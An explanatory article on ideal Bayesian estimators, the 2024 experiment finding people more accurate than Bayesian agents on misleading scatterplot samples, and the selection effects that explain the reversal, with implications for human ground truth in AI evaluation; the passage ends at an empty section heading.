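# Human judgement against the ideal Bayesian estimator on extreme samples, and its use as ground truth in AI evaluation

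## What is an ideal Bayesian estimator, and what makes a sample extreme?

In statistics, estimation means working out an unknown quantity from a limited sample of data. Suppose the quantity is the correlation between the lengths of people's first names and surnames. This is a number between −1 and 1, where 0 means that knowing one length doesn't help you predict the other. Somebody plots seven people on a chart, and the dots happen to rise from left to right, with a correlation of 0.60. In the whole population the two lengths are almost unrelated, but the viewer has no way of knowing that. What should the viewer conclude about the population?

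In *Trust Your Gut*, Koonchanok, Papka and Reda (2024) asked people recruited online this question about names and 23 others. Each participant saw a chart of 7, 15 or 30 points, sampled by computer from a model with a known correlation (0.03 for names). The researchers compared people's answers with those of a Bayesian estimator, the usual standard for this kind of judgement. People did worse than the estimator overall, but on average they came closer to the truth when the sample was badly misleading. How to interpret this result depends on what the estimator is guaranteed to do. The result also matters for AI evaluation, which often uses human judgement as the standard.

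### Combining a belief with a sample

A Bayesian estimator starts from a prior, which is what the viewer believes about the true value before seeing the sample. For example, a viewer who doubts that name lengths are strongly correlated might hold a bell-shaped (normal) prior with mean m = 0 and standard deviation t = 0.2. This viewer is about 95% sure that the true correlation lies between −0.4 and 0.4.

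The estimator also needs the likelihood, which is how probable the observed sample would be for each possible true value. We assume the sampling noise is normal too, with standard deviation s = 0.4, because the correlation in a sample of only seven points is routinely about 0.4 away from zero even when the two quantities are unrelated. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood at every possible true value and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. This gives the posterior, which is the viewer's belief after seeing the chart.

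With a normal prior and normal noise, the centre of the posterior comes out as a weighted average of the prior mean m and the sample value x:

estimate = (1 − w)m + wx, where w = t² / (t² + s²)

The weight on the sample, w, is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.16) = 0.2, so the estimate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12. The viewer should therefore move from believing there is no link to believing there is perhaps a faint one, much weaker than the dots show. The posterior standard deviation is 0.18, barely below the viewer's initial 0.2, because seven dots provide very little information.

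The less noisy a sample is relative to the spread of the prior, the closer the estimate is to the data. Course slides from MIT (2017) apply the formula to a basketball player who makes 85% of her free throws in one season. The prior for her career average has mean 75 and variance 36, and a season's figure varies around the career average with variance 16. The weight on the sample is 36/52, or 0.69, and the estimate is 81.9, most of the way from 75 to 85. Larger samples also get more weight, because they are less noisy. If the correlation of 0.60 had come from thirty people rather than seven, the noise would be about 0.19, the weight about 0.54, and the same sceptical viewer should answer 0.32.

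In the limiting case of a flat prior, a viewer has no preference among the possible values, so they put a weight of 1 on the sample and repeat it as their estimate. Koonchanok and colleagues ran the calculation for an informed agent, which starts from the participant's stated prior, and for a flat-prior agent, which learns only from the sample.

### What "ideal" means

The error of an estimate is the estimate minus the true value. For the seven-dot chart it is 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.09. A single error is weak evidence about the rule that produced the estimate, because any rule can come close by chance. To judge the rule, we can imagine thousands of new seven-dot charts from the same population, with the viewer applying the same formula to each. The average error over all of them is the bias. The spread is the standard deviation of the estimates, which measures how much they vary around their own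 average. The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, and it equals the bias squared plus the spread squared.

Hoff (2013), in *Bayes estimators*, works this out for a prior centred on zero. Writing θ for the true value and allowing any prior mean, the result is

mean squared error = (1 − w)²(m − θ)² + w²s²

Giving the sample less weight makes the noise term on the right smaller and the bias term on the left larger. For the names, the Bayesian rule has a bias of −0.024 and a spread of 0.08, which gives a mean squared error of 0.007. Taking every chart at face value has no bias, but its mean squared error is 0.16, about 23 times as large. A Bayesian estimator almost always has some bias. MIT's *Some Topics in Bayesian Statistics* (2015) proves that, under squared error, an estimator can be both Bayesian and unbiased only if it makes no errors.

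Shrinking the estimate toward the prior mean helps only if the true value is reasonably near that mean. Hoff makes this point about such an estimator, remarking that it does better only where one thinks the true value is likely to be. With these numbers, and with the noise held fixed, the sceptical viewer does better than one who believes the chart only if the true correlation is weaker than about 0.49 in either direction.

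An ideal estimator is one with the lowest possible average squared error, where the average is taken over every possible sample and every possible true value, with each true value weighted by its prior probability. The posterior mean meets this definition. Given a sample, the expected squared error of any answer is the posterior variance plus the squared distance between that answer and the posterior mean. The variance is the same for every answer, so the error is smallest when the answer is the posterior mean and the distance is zero.

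The guarantee holds only if the prior and the likelihood are both correct. A prior is correct if true values occur as often as it implies. The best estimate also depends on how error is scored. It is the posterior mean for squared error and the posterior median for absolute error, which are equal when the posterior is a bell curve.

The table applies three rules to the seven-dot problem to show what the guarantee does not determine. The last column is an average over all the topics the prior covers, not just names.

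| Rule | Weight on the sample | Answer to this chart | Mean squared error for names (true value 0.03) | Mean squared error averaged over the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the chart | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.040 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.007 | 0.032 |
| Believe the chart | 1 | 0.60 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

The ideal estimator does best on average over everything the prior allows for, but it need not be the closest on a given sample, or even on a given topic. Someone who always answers 0 without looking at the data beats it on this chart, and would keep beating it on other charts about names. That person does worse over the whole range of topics, because some pairs of quantities really are related and an answer of 0 is wrong for all of them.

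A person may also fall short of the ideal for different reasons. Jessica Hullman, in a blog post about a paper with Alex Kale and Jason Hartline, lists four: starting from a different prior than the researchers assumed, misreading the display, departing from Bayes' rule when updating, and choosing the wrong action given the resulting belief. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to give participants what a rational agent would need to find the best answer. The three looked at 35 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to identify biased behaviour and found that only 6 had done this.

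### Extreme samples and surprising samples

An extreme sample is one far from the true value. The seven-dot chart is extreme because its correlation is 0.57 away from the true one. Koonchanok and colleagues measured extremeness in a similar way, as the sample's correlation minus the average correlation across 10,000 samples simulated from the same model. In their first experiment, 40.7% of samples were off by at least 0.2 and 14% by at least 0.4, so misleading charts were not rare. The experimenters could calculate how extreme a sample was only because they had built the model, so a participant looking at the chart could not.

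A sample is surprising when it falls far from what the estimator expected. Before seeing any data, the sceptical viewer can calculate the prior predictive distribution, which describes where the sample is likely to fall. It is centred on the prior mean and has variance t² + s². Its standard deviation here is 0.45, so about 18% of charts should fall at least as far from zero as 0.60 does, which makes this sample only mildly surprising.

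Extreme samples tend to surprise a person with good prior beliefs, but a person with poor ones may be surprised by a faithful sample or unsurprised by an extreme one. Another of the study's questions concerned time on social media and hours of sleep, for which the model's true correlation was −0.42. A viewer who expected no relationship would be surprised by a chart with a correlation of −0.42, even though the sample matched the true correlation. A viewer who was convinced that long first names go with long surnames would find nothing odd in the seven climbing dots, and would end up with a more mistaken belief than other viewers.

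The guarantee from the previous section is that the posterior mean has the lowest expected squared error for any given sample, however surprising, if the prior and the likelihood are right. This does not extend to extreme samples as a group, because classifying a sample as extreme requires the true value, which is available to neither the viewer nor the Bayesian calculation.

### Human judgement in AI evaluation

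The names experiment has a known true value because someone entered it into a computer. People who evaluate AI systems don't always have one. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide to studying the records AI systems produce, distinguishes features a program can count, such as the number of messages, from features such as harmfulness or tone, which need several human raters because raters often disagree and have their own biases.

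Such evaluations use human judgement in three different ways: to supply reference answers, to provide a human baseline and to grade outputs. The reporting checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) has separate entries for the validity of the ground truth, human reference performance and human judges.

A reference answer is the answer an evaluation scores against. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses human judgements as the reference on a benchmark of customer-service tasks, because counting disagreements among automated evaluators cannot show which of them is correct. The annotators did not see any automated verdicts. Two people reading the same policy document still found it comparatively hard to agree on whether an agent had complied with it. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), experienced specialists label model responses, a senior expert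 settles their disagreements, and the resulting "gold" labels become the standard for calibrating AI judges. Both papers use the human answer in place of the true value, though the two may differ.

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on a task. People take the test as well as the model, and the answer key comes from a separate source. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 AI models and 153 people questions about images, and found that the comparison depended heavily on how people took the test. Thirteen of the models outscored people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, but on the same questions only six outscored people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of the 101 benchmark reports they audited, 52 gave no human baseline. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and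 biological tests of AI, developers should state how many people took part and how their test differed from the model's.

A grader reads what the model produced and gives it a mark. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), participants read transcripts of AI models' conversations and scored them from 1 to 5 on the same rubric that an AI judge had used. In *EverydayBench* (2026), two human graders scored 72 rubric components of AI agents' work and agreed with a kappa of 0.642, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI judge agreed with them about as well, at 0.628. Graders can also supply reference answers, because their marks become reference answers when someone uses them to check a machine rater, an AI model that rates work in a person's place.

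A human mistake affects an evaluation differently depending on the person's role in it. In the names example, the true value is 0.03. Suppose a person looks at the chart and says 0.30, while an AI model says 0.05. If the person is the baseline, both answers are compared with 0.03, and the model does better, with an error of 0.02 against the person's 0.27. If the person's answer is the reference answer, the model is marked wrong by 0.25, and another model that said 0.30 would get full marks. If the person is the grader, the model's mark depends on how someone who believes in a moderate link reacts to being told that there is hardly any.

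## What did the experiment that found a human advantage do?

Researchers who study how people read charts have often compared a viewer's conclusion with a Bayesian one and treated any gap as a mistake. Koonchanok and colleagues instead compared both conclusions with the true value, and expected that people who departed from Bayes' rule would sometimes be more accurate than the Bayesian calculation. In their example, a chart shows shark attacks rising with ice cream sales. A Bayesian calculation moves at least slightly toward a positive correlation, but a person may find the idea so implausible that they become more convinced than before that there is no link. That reaction isn't Bayesian, but it gives the better answer when the pattern in the chart is a fluke. The example is awkward, though, because shark attacks and ice cream sales do both rise in summer.

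The researchers predicted that people would be less accurate overall than both Bayesian agents but more accurate on extreme samples, especially when the sample was small and people agree about the topic. In the first of two experiments, they tested this on 222 adults in the United States, recruited through the website Prolific and paid $5 for about 18 minutes' work.

### A single trial

Participants gave their beliefs with two sliders. The first set the most likely relationship between two quantities, from negative through none to positive. The second set their confidence, from highly uncertain to highly certain. For the question about name lengths, a trial went like this:

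1. The participant read the question and set both sliders to show what they believed before seeing any data.
2. A chart of 7, 15 or 30 people appeared beside a chart of the participant's own prediction.
3. The participant rated how reliable the sample seemed.
4. The participant set the first two sliders again to show their updated belief. The instructions left it to them "how much (or little)" to adjust.

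Few people could say what a given amount of uncertainty about a correlation looks like on a chart. To help participants, the screen showed imaginary samples in grey while they moved the sliders. Five times a second, it drew a new sample that might turn up if the current slider settings were true. A participant who chose a positive relationship and low confidence would see dots that usually sloped upward, but at very different angles. The real sample was shown in black and stayed still.

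Behind the sliders was a model of a straight line with noise:

y = β₀ + βx + ε

Here x and y are the two quantities, such as the lengths of first names and surnames, and β is the slope of the line. The slope varies from sample to sample, following a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The first slider set μ, between −1 and 1, and the second set σ, between 0 and 0.6. β₀ moves the whole line up or down, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and ε moves each dot off the line, with a standard deviation of 0.45. Koonchanok and colleagues treat μ as the strength of the correlation, and the true value of 0.03 for name lengths is a value of μ. Since σ also has a true value, participants had to estimate both μ and σ on every topic.

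Before the 24 trials that counted, participants answered screening questions, took a tutorial and did one practice trial. The tutorial warned them that samples, particularly small ones, could be noisy. Four extra trials told participants where to put the sliders, to check that they were paying attention.

### Where the true values came from

Before the experiment, 61 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, used the same sliders to answer 40 questions about everyday topics. The researchers averaged the answers to each question and used these averages, rather than measured data, as the true μ and σ in the model. They picked 24 of the questions: six with a positive relationship, six with a negative one and 12 with a μ of about zero. For alcohol consumption and stress, the averages were μ = 0.394 and σ = 0.166. For time on social media and hours of sleep they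 were −0.422 and 0.146, and for name lengths 0.03 and 0.236.

These values count as true for scoring because the computer generated the samples from them. But they describe the model rather than real drinkers or sleepers, and they favour any participant whose opinions resemble the crowd's.

The researchers also used the workers' answers to measure consensus. Within each group of topics (positive, negative and unrelated), they labelled the half on which answers varied least as high consensus and the other half as low consensus. Name lengths and sleep were high-consensus topics, while alcohol and stress was a low-consensus topic. The researchers expected participants to have stronger priors on high-consensus topics and to rely more on the chart for low-consensus ones.

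### Samples, agents and scores

Each participant saw eight samples of each size, four on high-consensus topics and four on low-consensus ones. The computer drew the samples at random, so the researchers did not control how misleading each one was. They then calculated each sample's extremeness, ΔR, as its correlation minus the average correlation in the simulations. They needed the simulations because correlation depends on how widely the dots scatter around the line as well as on the slope, so a slope of 0.4 does not generally produce a correlation of 0.4. A negative ΔR means that the sample erred toward a negative correlation. Large values of ΔR occur more often with small samples and with models that have a large σ.

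For every trial, the researchers also ran the informed and flat-prior agents on the dots the participant had seen. The informed agent's prior came from the participant's first slider settings, so it differed from the participant only in how it combined prior belief with the data. Each agent produced a μ and a σ to compare with the participant's second answer.

The score for μ is called divergence:

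divergence = (answer − true value) / 2 × 100

The division by 2 accounts for the slider's range of −1 to 1, so a divergence of 100 is the slider's full width. The true value for name lengths is 0.03, so an answer of 0.13 has a divergence of 5.

The 222 participants were divided into three groups of 74, and each group saw a different kind of chart. Scatterplots showed every data point in full. Bar charts grouped the people or places in the sample, for example into low and high income, and showed the average for each group. Icon arrays also split the sample into low and high groups, but showed one icon per data point and used colour for the second quantity.

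The experiment produced 5,328 responses. The researchers fitted a regression that used extremeness, the estimator (person, informed agent or flat-prior agent), chart type, consensus and sample size to predict divergence. The regression also allowed for differences among participants and topics. The results below are estimates from it.

### Accuracy overall

| | People | Informed agent | Flat-prior agent |
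|---|---|---|---|
| Mean divergence (0 is ideal) | −1.36 | −1.02 | 0.34 |
| Spread of divergence | 13.9 | 9.83 | 4.21 |
| Change in divergence per unit of extremeness | 14.3 | 18.8 | 31.4 |
| Overconfidence about σ (0 is ideal) | 33.1 | 24.7 | −9.15 |

All three mean divergences are tiny. People's average of −1.36 amounts to less than 0.03 on the slider. The means are small partly because divergence is signed, so answers that are too high cancel answers that are too low. This brings the flat-prior agent's mean much closer to zero, because random samples are off in one direction about as often as in the other.

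The flat-prior agent came closest on this measure, which surprised the researchers. They had expected the informed agent to do better because it used what participants knew. They concluded that participants' priors were a less reliable guide than the samples. The difference between people and the informed agent is less clear. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the value with 95% probability under the regression model, runs from −1.81 to −0.87 for people and from −1.38 to −0.65 for the informed agent, a substantial overlap.

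The gap in spread is much larger. After the regression accounted for extremeness and the other factors, the remaining standard deviation of people's divergences was 13.9, or about 0.28 on the slider, more than three times the flat-prior agent's. A typical individual could therefore be far from the true value even though people's average was close to it.

### The reversal on extreme samples

The third row of the table gives each estimator's sensitivity to misleading data. All three moved in the direction of the misleading data, but people moved the least. If the sample's correlation is 0.4 too high, the flat-prior agent's answer rises by 0.4 × 31.4, or about 12.6 points of divergence. That is 0.25 on the slider, compared with 0.15 for the informed agent and 0.11 for the average person. If the flat-prior agent's movement counts as a weight of 1 on the sample, the informed agent gave the sample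 a weight of about 0.60 and people gave it about 0.46.

Koonchanok and colleagues then used the regression to compare the size of people's average error with the size of each agent's at different levels of extremeness.

| Extremeness of the sample | People against the informed agent | People against the flat-prior agent |
|---|---|---|
| ΔR = 0 | Agent 2.13 times closer | Agent 3.82 times closer |
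| ΔR = 0.2 | People 1.12 times closer | People 2.97 times closer |
| ΔR = 0.4 | People 1.73 times closer | People 4.04 times closer |

On a perfectly faithful sample, both agents clearly beat people. At an extremeness of 0.2, there is no clear difference between people and the informed agent: the estimated factor between them is 1.12, with a credible interval of 0.81 to 1.52. At 0.4, people beat the informed agent by a factor with a credible interval of 1.33 to 2.16, so the reversal is unlikely to be an accident of estimation. Samples at least this extreme made up 14% of the total.

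The factors compare average answers. A factor of 1.73 means the informed agent's average error was 1.73 times people's average error. It doesn't directly measure how often a single participant would beat the agent on a single chart.

The researchers also noticed a cluster of human answers with almost exactly zero divergence, most visibly on high-consensus topics, and took it as a sign that many participants were correcting for extreme samples. But for half of the topics, the slider's "no correlation" mark was roughly the right answer, so a participant could land in that cluster by leaving the slider in the middle.

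### Consensus, sample size and chart type

People were much less sensitive to extremeness on high-consensus topics (10.6) than on low-consensus ones (17.9). Their average error was also smaller on high-consensus topics, where all three estimators had a mean divergence of about zero. On low-consensus topics, the mean divergence was −2.75 for people and −2.08 for the informed agent. The flat-prior agent, which used no one's opinions, barely changed (0.18 on high-consensus topics and 0.49 on low-consensus ones).

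People also gave less weight to small samples, as they should. Their sensitivity was 9.4 with seven points, 13.3 with fifteen and 20.2 with thirty. Their sensitivity at thirty points was no lower than the informed agent's overall figure of 18.8, which suggests that people resisted misleading data mostly when samples were smaller.

*Could Humans Outshine AI in Visual Data Analysis?* (Koonchanok and Reda, 2024), an early version of the study, suggests that the informed agent didn't show the same pattern. Both agents' sensitivities at each sample size were close to their overall values, and the paper doesn't explain why. This is odd, because Bayes' rule gives a small sample less weight. In the name-length example of a sceptical viewer, the correct weight on the sample rose from 0.2 with seven points to 0.54 with thirty. If the agent gave seven points more weight than it should have, some of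 people's advantage on small samples would be an advantage over a poorly specified calculation.

People did best with icon arrays, although the researchers had expected scatterplots to work best because people judge correlations from them well. People's mean divergence was −0.49 with icon arrays, −1.52 with scatterplots and −2.06 with bar charts. The icon array result was about level with the informed agent's −1.18. Koonchanok and colleagues suggest that icon arrays help people reason about conditional probabilities, such as how common high incomes are among people with long educations. But icon arrays also had the widest spread, 16.7 against about 12.4 for the other two charts, so individual answers were less dependable even though the average was better. People's sensitivity to extreme samples was similar for all three charts.

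### Overconfidence

People did much worse on the second slider, which asked them to estimate σ, or how much the slope varies from one sample to another. They put it far too low. The error is scored like divergence, with 100 points equal to the slider's full range of 0 to 0.6. People were overconfident by 33.1 points and the informed agent by 24.7. The flat-prior agent was too cautious by 9.15 points and was almost always the closest to the true uncertainty.

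Some of the informed agent's error here probably came from the participants, because its prior included the confidence they stated before seeing the chart. It was still closer to the true σ than they were. A participant could therefore resist a misleading chart and estimate the correlation well while being much too sure of that estimate.

### Experiment 2

In the second experiment, the researchers tested whether people's knowledge of a topic could make up for noisier data. They recruited 148 new participants and showed them all scatterplots. The model used half the original σ in 12 of the 24 trials and double the original in the other 12. For name lengths, σ would be 0.118 or 0.472, and at the higher value the slope in a sample would often be 0.5 above or below the true value. The researchers also reduced the random scatter of individual dots from 0.45 to 0.3, so that more of the noise came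 from σ.

The researchers predicted that the gap between people and the agents would narrow under high uncertainty, because intuition would matter relatively more when the data were poor. They also predicted that consensus would help most when uncertainty was high.

Both predictions failed. The informed agent's average answer was 2.04 times closer to the true value than people's when uncertainty was low and 1.89 times closer when it was high, with credible intervals that overlap almost completely. The flat-prior agent's was 11.7 times closer at low uncertainty and 13.3 times closer at high uncertainty. Both flat-prior figures are very imprecise. The interval for the second runs from 5.64 to 225.88, probably because the agent's average error was so close to zero that the ratio is unstable.

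People's sensitivity to extreme samples did vary with both factors:

| | Low consensus | High consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled uncertainty | 23.8 | 15.5 |
| Halved uncertainty | 18.1 | 10.0 |

Consensus lowered sensitivity by about 8 in each row. If people had been using shared knowledge to compensate for noise, the drop would have been larger in the top row. To check this, the researchers fitted a second regression without an interaction between consensus and uncertainty. When they compared how well the two regressions should predict new data, the simpler one received more than 99% of the weight. Consensus and low uncertainty each helped people ignore misleading samples, and neither effect depended on the other.

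Koonchanok and colleagues report these sensitivities for people but not for the agents, and they do not repeat the comparison at different levels of extremeness. The evidence for the reversal therefore comes from Experiment 1.

### How the researchers interpret the results

Koonchanok and colleagues think people carry an internal model of how the world works and use it to discount data that look implausible. They describe this as a heuristic that is useful because it departs from Bayesian reasoning. An analyst who sees a surprising jump in sales, for example, may be right to conclude that little has changed. Zgraggen and colleagues had earlier found that people exploring charts often report patterns that aren't real. Koonchanok and colleagues think their own results are more favourable to people, provided that those people have good intuitions about the topic.

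Designers of data-analysis software often try to push users toward the Bayesian answer, which the researchers warn could be counterproductive. They propose using statistical methods for large, reliable datasets and leaving small, doubtful ones to people. They acknowledge that this would be difficult because the software would have to predict how extreme a sample is before it could decide who should interpret it.

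They also offer an explanation for people's greater spread. A participant has to perceive the chart and then express a belief by moving sliders, and can make errors at both stages. The Bayesian calculations use the data directly, and their results are recorded exactly. Better ways of eliciting beliefs might therefore reduce the spread without removing the advantage on extreme samples, though neither experiment tested this.

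Koonchanok and colleagues list several limits. Thirty points is still a small dataset, and they expect statistical methods to have a greater advantage on larger ones. The topics were common-sense ones, so the results may not carry over to contentious or specialist subjects. They tested only three kinds of chart, and the participants were online workers who were probably not experts in data analysis. The procedure was also more rigid than real analysis, where analysts choose which charts to look at, often because of what they already believe, and can go back for more data. The researchers ask for replications with practising data scientists under more realistic conditions.

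### Earlier and later research

Nobody appears to have published such a replication. The closest to a second set of results is an early version that Koonchanok and Reda prepared for a workshop in Honolulu in May 2024. It has 74 participants and 1,776 responses, and its sensitivities are almost the same as in the full study, at 13.5 for people, 18.6 for the informed agent and 31.7 for the flat-prior agent. But they call it a preliminary version of that study, and each chart group in Experiment 1 also had 74 people, so the participants may well be the same. The "AI" in its title refers to the two Bayesian calculations, and the study didn't use a language model.

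The workshop paper also explains how people can do better than the agents on so many charts and still do worse overall. Faithful samples are more common than extreme ones, and the agents do better on faithful samples. When ΔR was zero, people's error was 1.62 points larger than the informed agent's and 2.37 points larger than the flat-prior agent's.

The same group had earlier shown people both spurious and genuine scatterplots, in an experiment reported in *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues, 2023). People who stated their beliefs beforehand made moderately fewer false discoveries. Drawing their attention to counterevidence or to the sample's uncertainty brought no significant further benefit. Every participant in the 2024 experiments stated a belief before seeing the chart, so they may have been more resistant to misleading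 data than someone who comes across a chart in a report.

The group has since moved toward building tools. In *Assist, Don't Analyze*, Koonchanok, Kale and Reda (2025) designed an interface where a user types a question and gets a linear model and charts of its variables. The paper doesn't test the human advantage again.

In *Information sampling and Bayesian belief formation in statistical judgment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 421 people as they judged correlations from scatterplots. Participants tended to underestimate the strength of correlations. A Bayesian model that received only the points people had looked at predicted both their judgements and this bias with high accuracy. This suggests a different reason for people's low sensitivity in the 2024 experiments. They may have taken in only some of the dots, and a Bayesian with less evidence would also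 stay closer to the prior.

Wang, Borland and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualization or Rationalization?*, found behaviour closer to the scepticism that Koonchanok and colleagues describe. They combined a large online experiment with interviews in which people thought aloud while looking at ambiguous scatterplots. When a pattern conflicted with what participants believed about cause and effect, they often tried to explain it away, for example with a hidden third factor or selection bias in the data. When it agreed with their beliefs, they tended to accept it and add supporting details from their own knowledge. Reading charts this way gives some protection against misleading samples that contradict a correct belief, but not against those that support a mistaken one.

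## Does the result show that people out-reason a Bayesian?

An estimator that gives every sample too little weight will beat a perfect Bayesian on extreme samples, even if it involves no reasoning. Koonchanok and colleagues found that people gave samples less weight than the informed agent did, so we would expect people to have some advantage on extreme samples. That advantage would be evidence of good judgement only if it were larger than underweighting can explain, or if people could tell which samples to distrust.

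### Why under-reaction wins on extreme samples

Subtracting the true value θ from the weighted-average estimate, (1 − w)m + wx, gives the error:

error = (1 − w)(m − θ) + w(x − θ)

The first term is the part of the error in the viewer's prior that remains in their estimate, and the second is the part of the sampling error that enters it. Giving the sample less weight leaves more of the prior's error and adds less of the sampling error.

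Now suppose we look only at samples that miss the true value by a distance d, whether too high or too low, and average over all the true values the prior allows. The prior's mistake and the sample's mistake are unrelated, so their product averages out to zero. The squared mistake in the prior averages t², the prior variance. This leaves

expected squared error at distance d = (1 − w)²t² + w²d²

The table compares three viewers whose prior has a standard deviation of 0.2. The noise in their samples is also 0.2, which is about right for a correlation measured in thirty people. The first viewer follows Bayes' rule, which gives the sample a weight of 0.5. The second under-reacts, giving it a weight of 0.3, and the third never looks at the data.

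| Distance of the sample from the true value | Samples at least this far off | Bayes (weight 0.5) | Under-reaction (weight 0.3) | Ignoring the data (weight 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.0100 | 0.0196 | 0.0400 |
| 0.2 | 32% | 0.0200 | 0.0232 | 0.0400 |
| 0.4 | 5% | 0.0500 | 0.0340 | 0.0400 |
| Average over all samples | | 0.0200 | 0.0232 | 0.0400 |

The Bayesian has the lowest error on average. But the under-reacting viewer does better once the sample is more than about 0.245 from the true value, which happens with 22% of samples. At a distance of 0.4, even the viewer who ignores the data and always gives the same answer beats the Bayesian, despite having no insight into misleading charts.

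The formula also gives the best weight for each distance, t² / (t² + d²). This equals the Bayesian weight only when d = s, so Bayes' rule is tuned to samples with a typical amount of error. Somebody who knew that a sample was off by 0.4 should give it a weight of 0.2, or a weight of 1 if they knew it had no error. The Bayesian doesn't know which kind of sample it has, so it must use one weight for both. A weight of 0.3 would be correct if the noise were about 0.31 instead of 0.2, so the under-reacting viewer behaves like a Bayesian who expects noisier data, and does well when the errors happen to be larger than usual.

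### Sorting by surprise reverses the result

Viewers can tell which samples are surprising but not which are extreme. If we sort the same samples by surprise, x − m, the advantage of under-reaction disappears.

The Bayesian's expected squared error on any sample is the posterior variance, which is 0.02 here. The expected squared error of any other answer is larger by the square of its distance from the Bayesian answer. The under-reacting viewer's answer differs from the Bayesian's by (0.5 − 0.3)(x − m), so the extra error is (0.5 − 0.3)²(x − m)², or 0.04(x − m)².

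| Distance of the sample from the prior mean | Bayes (weight 0.5) | Under-reaction (weight 0.3) | Ignoring the data (weight 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| 0.2 | 0.0200 | 0.0216 | 0.0300 |
| 0.4 | 0.0200 | 0.0264 | 0.0600 |
| 0.6 | 0.0200 | 0.0344 | 0.1100 |

Under-reaction adds no error when the chart looks as expected, but the average error it adds grows as the chart departs from what the viewer expected. Suppose a viewer expects a correlation of 0 and the chart shows 0.6. The Bayesian answer is 0.30, and a viewer who under-reacts answers 0.18. The viewer's answer is closer only if the true value is below 0.24, which happens about a third of the time.

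This may seem odd, because surprising samples really are more likely to be extreme. But the Bayesian weight already allows for that. When prior and noise are equally wide, half of any surprise is, on average, noise, and the Bayesian discounts the sample by exactly half. A viewer who discounts it again because it looks suspicious is counting the same suspicion twice. (Discounting surprising samples more heavily can be right if the noise produces occasional wild outliers, but then the bell-curve model was wrong to begin with.)

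Forecasters know a version of this problem. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out that the public usually judges forecasts only after a disaster. They mention the Italian scientists who were convicted, and later acquitted, over the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. To show how judging only extreme cases affects a comparison, they simulated 10,000 outcomes in which a predictable part accounted for one-third of the variance and chance for the rest. One forecaster knew the predictable part and reported it honestly. Another, whom they call the extremist, also knew it but always added 2.5. Over all cases, the honest forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the honest forecaster.

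Forecasters who exaggerate score better on trials selected for extreme outcomes, and cautious forecasters score better on trials selected for extreme sampling errors. In both cases, the evaluator has selected the trials by something the forecaster couldn't have known. Lerch and colleagues also found that the reversal disappears when outcomes are highly predictable. They know of no obvious way to emphasize extreme outcomes when scoring single-number forecasts without causing the reversal.

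Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives a simpler example from a supermarket. A forecast of a product's average sales is always above zero, so it is too high for every product that sold nothing on a given day, even if it gave the correct average. Tichy recommends grouping products by predicted sales and checking whether each group's average sales match the prediction.

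The equivalent for charts is to group trials by what the participant could see. Koonchanok and colleagues recorded a prior and a sample for every trial, so their data would allow this comparison, but the paper reports results only by extremeness. Grouping by what was visible would also be more useful for the software they have in mind, which would hand doubtful samples to people. To predict which samples are extreme, the software would need its own estimate of the true value, and if that estimate were good, it could report the estimate instead of asking a person.

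Sorting by surprise is safe because the posterior already takes the data into account. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) quotes the statistician Dawid's 1994 version of this argument and describes an exception. Selection can affect a Bayesian's conclusions if the true value is the same in every repetition instead of being drawn afresh from the prior. In a chart experiment, the guarantee therefore holds across many topics with a realistic mixture of true values, but not for one topic or for a set of topics chosen because people were right about them.

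### True values that came from a crowd

The study's true values were the average beliefs of online workers, so participants who shared those beliefs had priors centred on the right answers.

If the viewer's prior mean is right, the first term of the error disappears, leaving w(x − θ). Reducing the weight w then improves the answer on every sample. In the example above, the average squared error falls from 0.010 for the Bayesian to 0.0036 for the under-reacting viewer and to zero for someone who ignores the data. If the shared prior mean is instead wrong by 0.4, the order reverses, and the three errors are 0.050, 0.082 and 0.160.

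The participants' average prior seems to have been close to the crowd's. We can estimate it by treating the informed agent's average answer as a weighted average of the flat-prior agent's answer, with a weight of about 0.60, and the participants' average prior. The published averages then imply that the priors were about 3 points of divergence too low, or 0.06 on the slider. The same calculation with people's own answers gives nearly the same figure. The estimate is rough, and errors in opposite directions on different topics cancel out in it.

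A crowd that gave these priors as its final answers, without seeing a chart, would therefore have had an average error of about 3 points however extreme the sample was. When the sample's correlation was 0.4 too high, the average error estimated from the study's regression was about 4.4 points for people, 6.5 for the informed agent and 12.9 for the flat-prior agent. The crowd that saw no chart would have had a lower error than all three, on the same measure that showed a human advantage.

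The consensus result has the same weakness. People resisted misleading samples better on high-consensus topics. They may have used reliable knowledge to judge the data, or they may have just kept initial estimates that were already close to the right answer. The researchers defined high consensus as close agreement among the workers who supplied the true values, so a new participant was more likely to start near the right answer on those topics.

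In real data, a widely shared belief can be wrong, and relying on it then makes judgements less accurate. *When one graph judgment leads to another* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which people were more likely to see a trend in a graph when the trend fitted what they already believed. A fairer test would take the true correlations from measured data on topics where popular opinion is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

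People don't always avoid seeing false patterns, even when the true values are based on crowd beliefs. *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* used crowd beliefs to decide which topics had a positive, negative or zero correlation. Among participants who stated a belief before seeing the chart, 47.2% of the relationships they reported didn't exist in the model, compared with 53.5% among those who didn't state one. The experiment deliberately included many small samples, so the rates would probably be lower with ordinary data.

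### Average answers and individual answers

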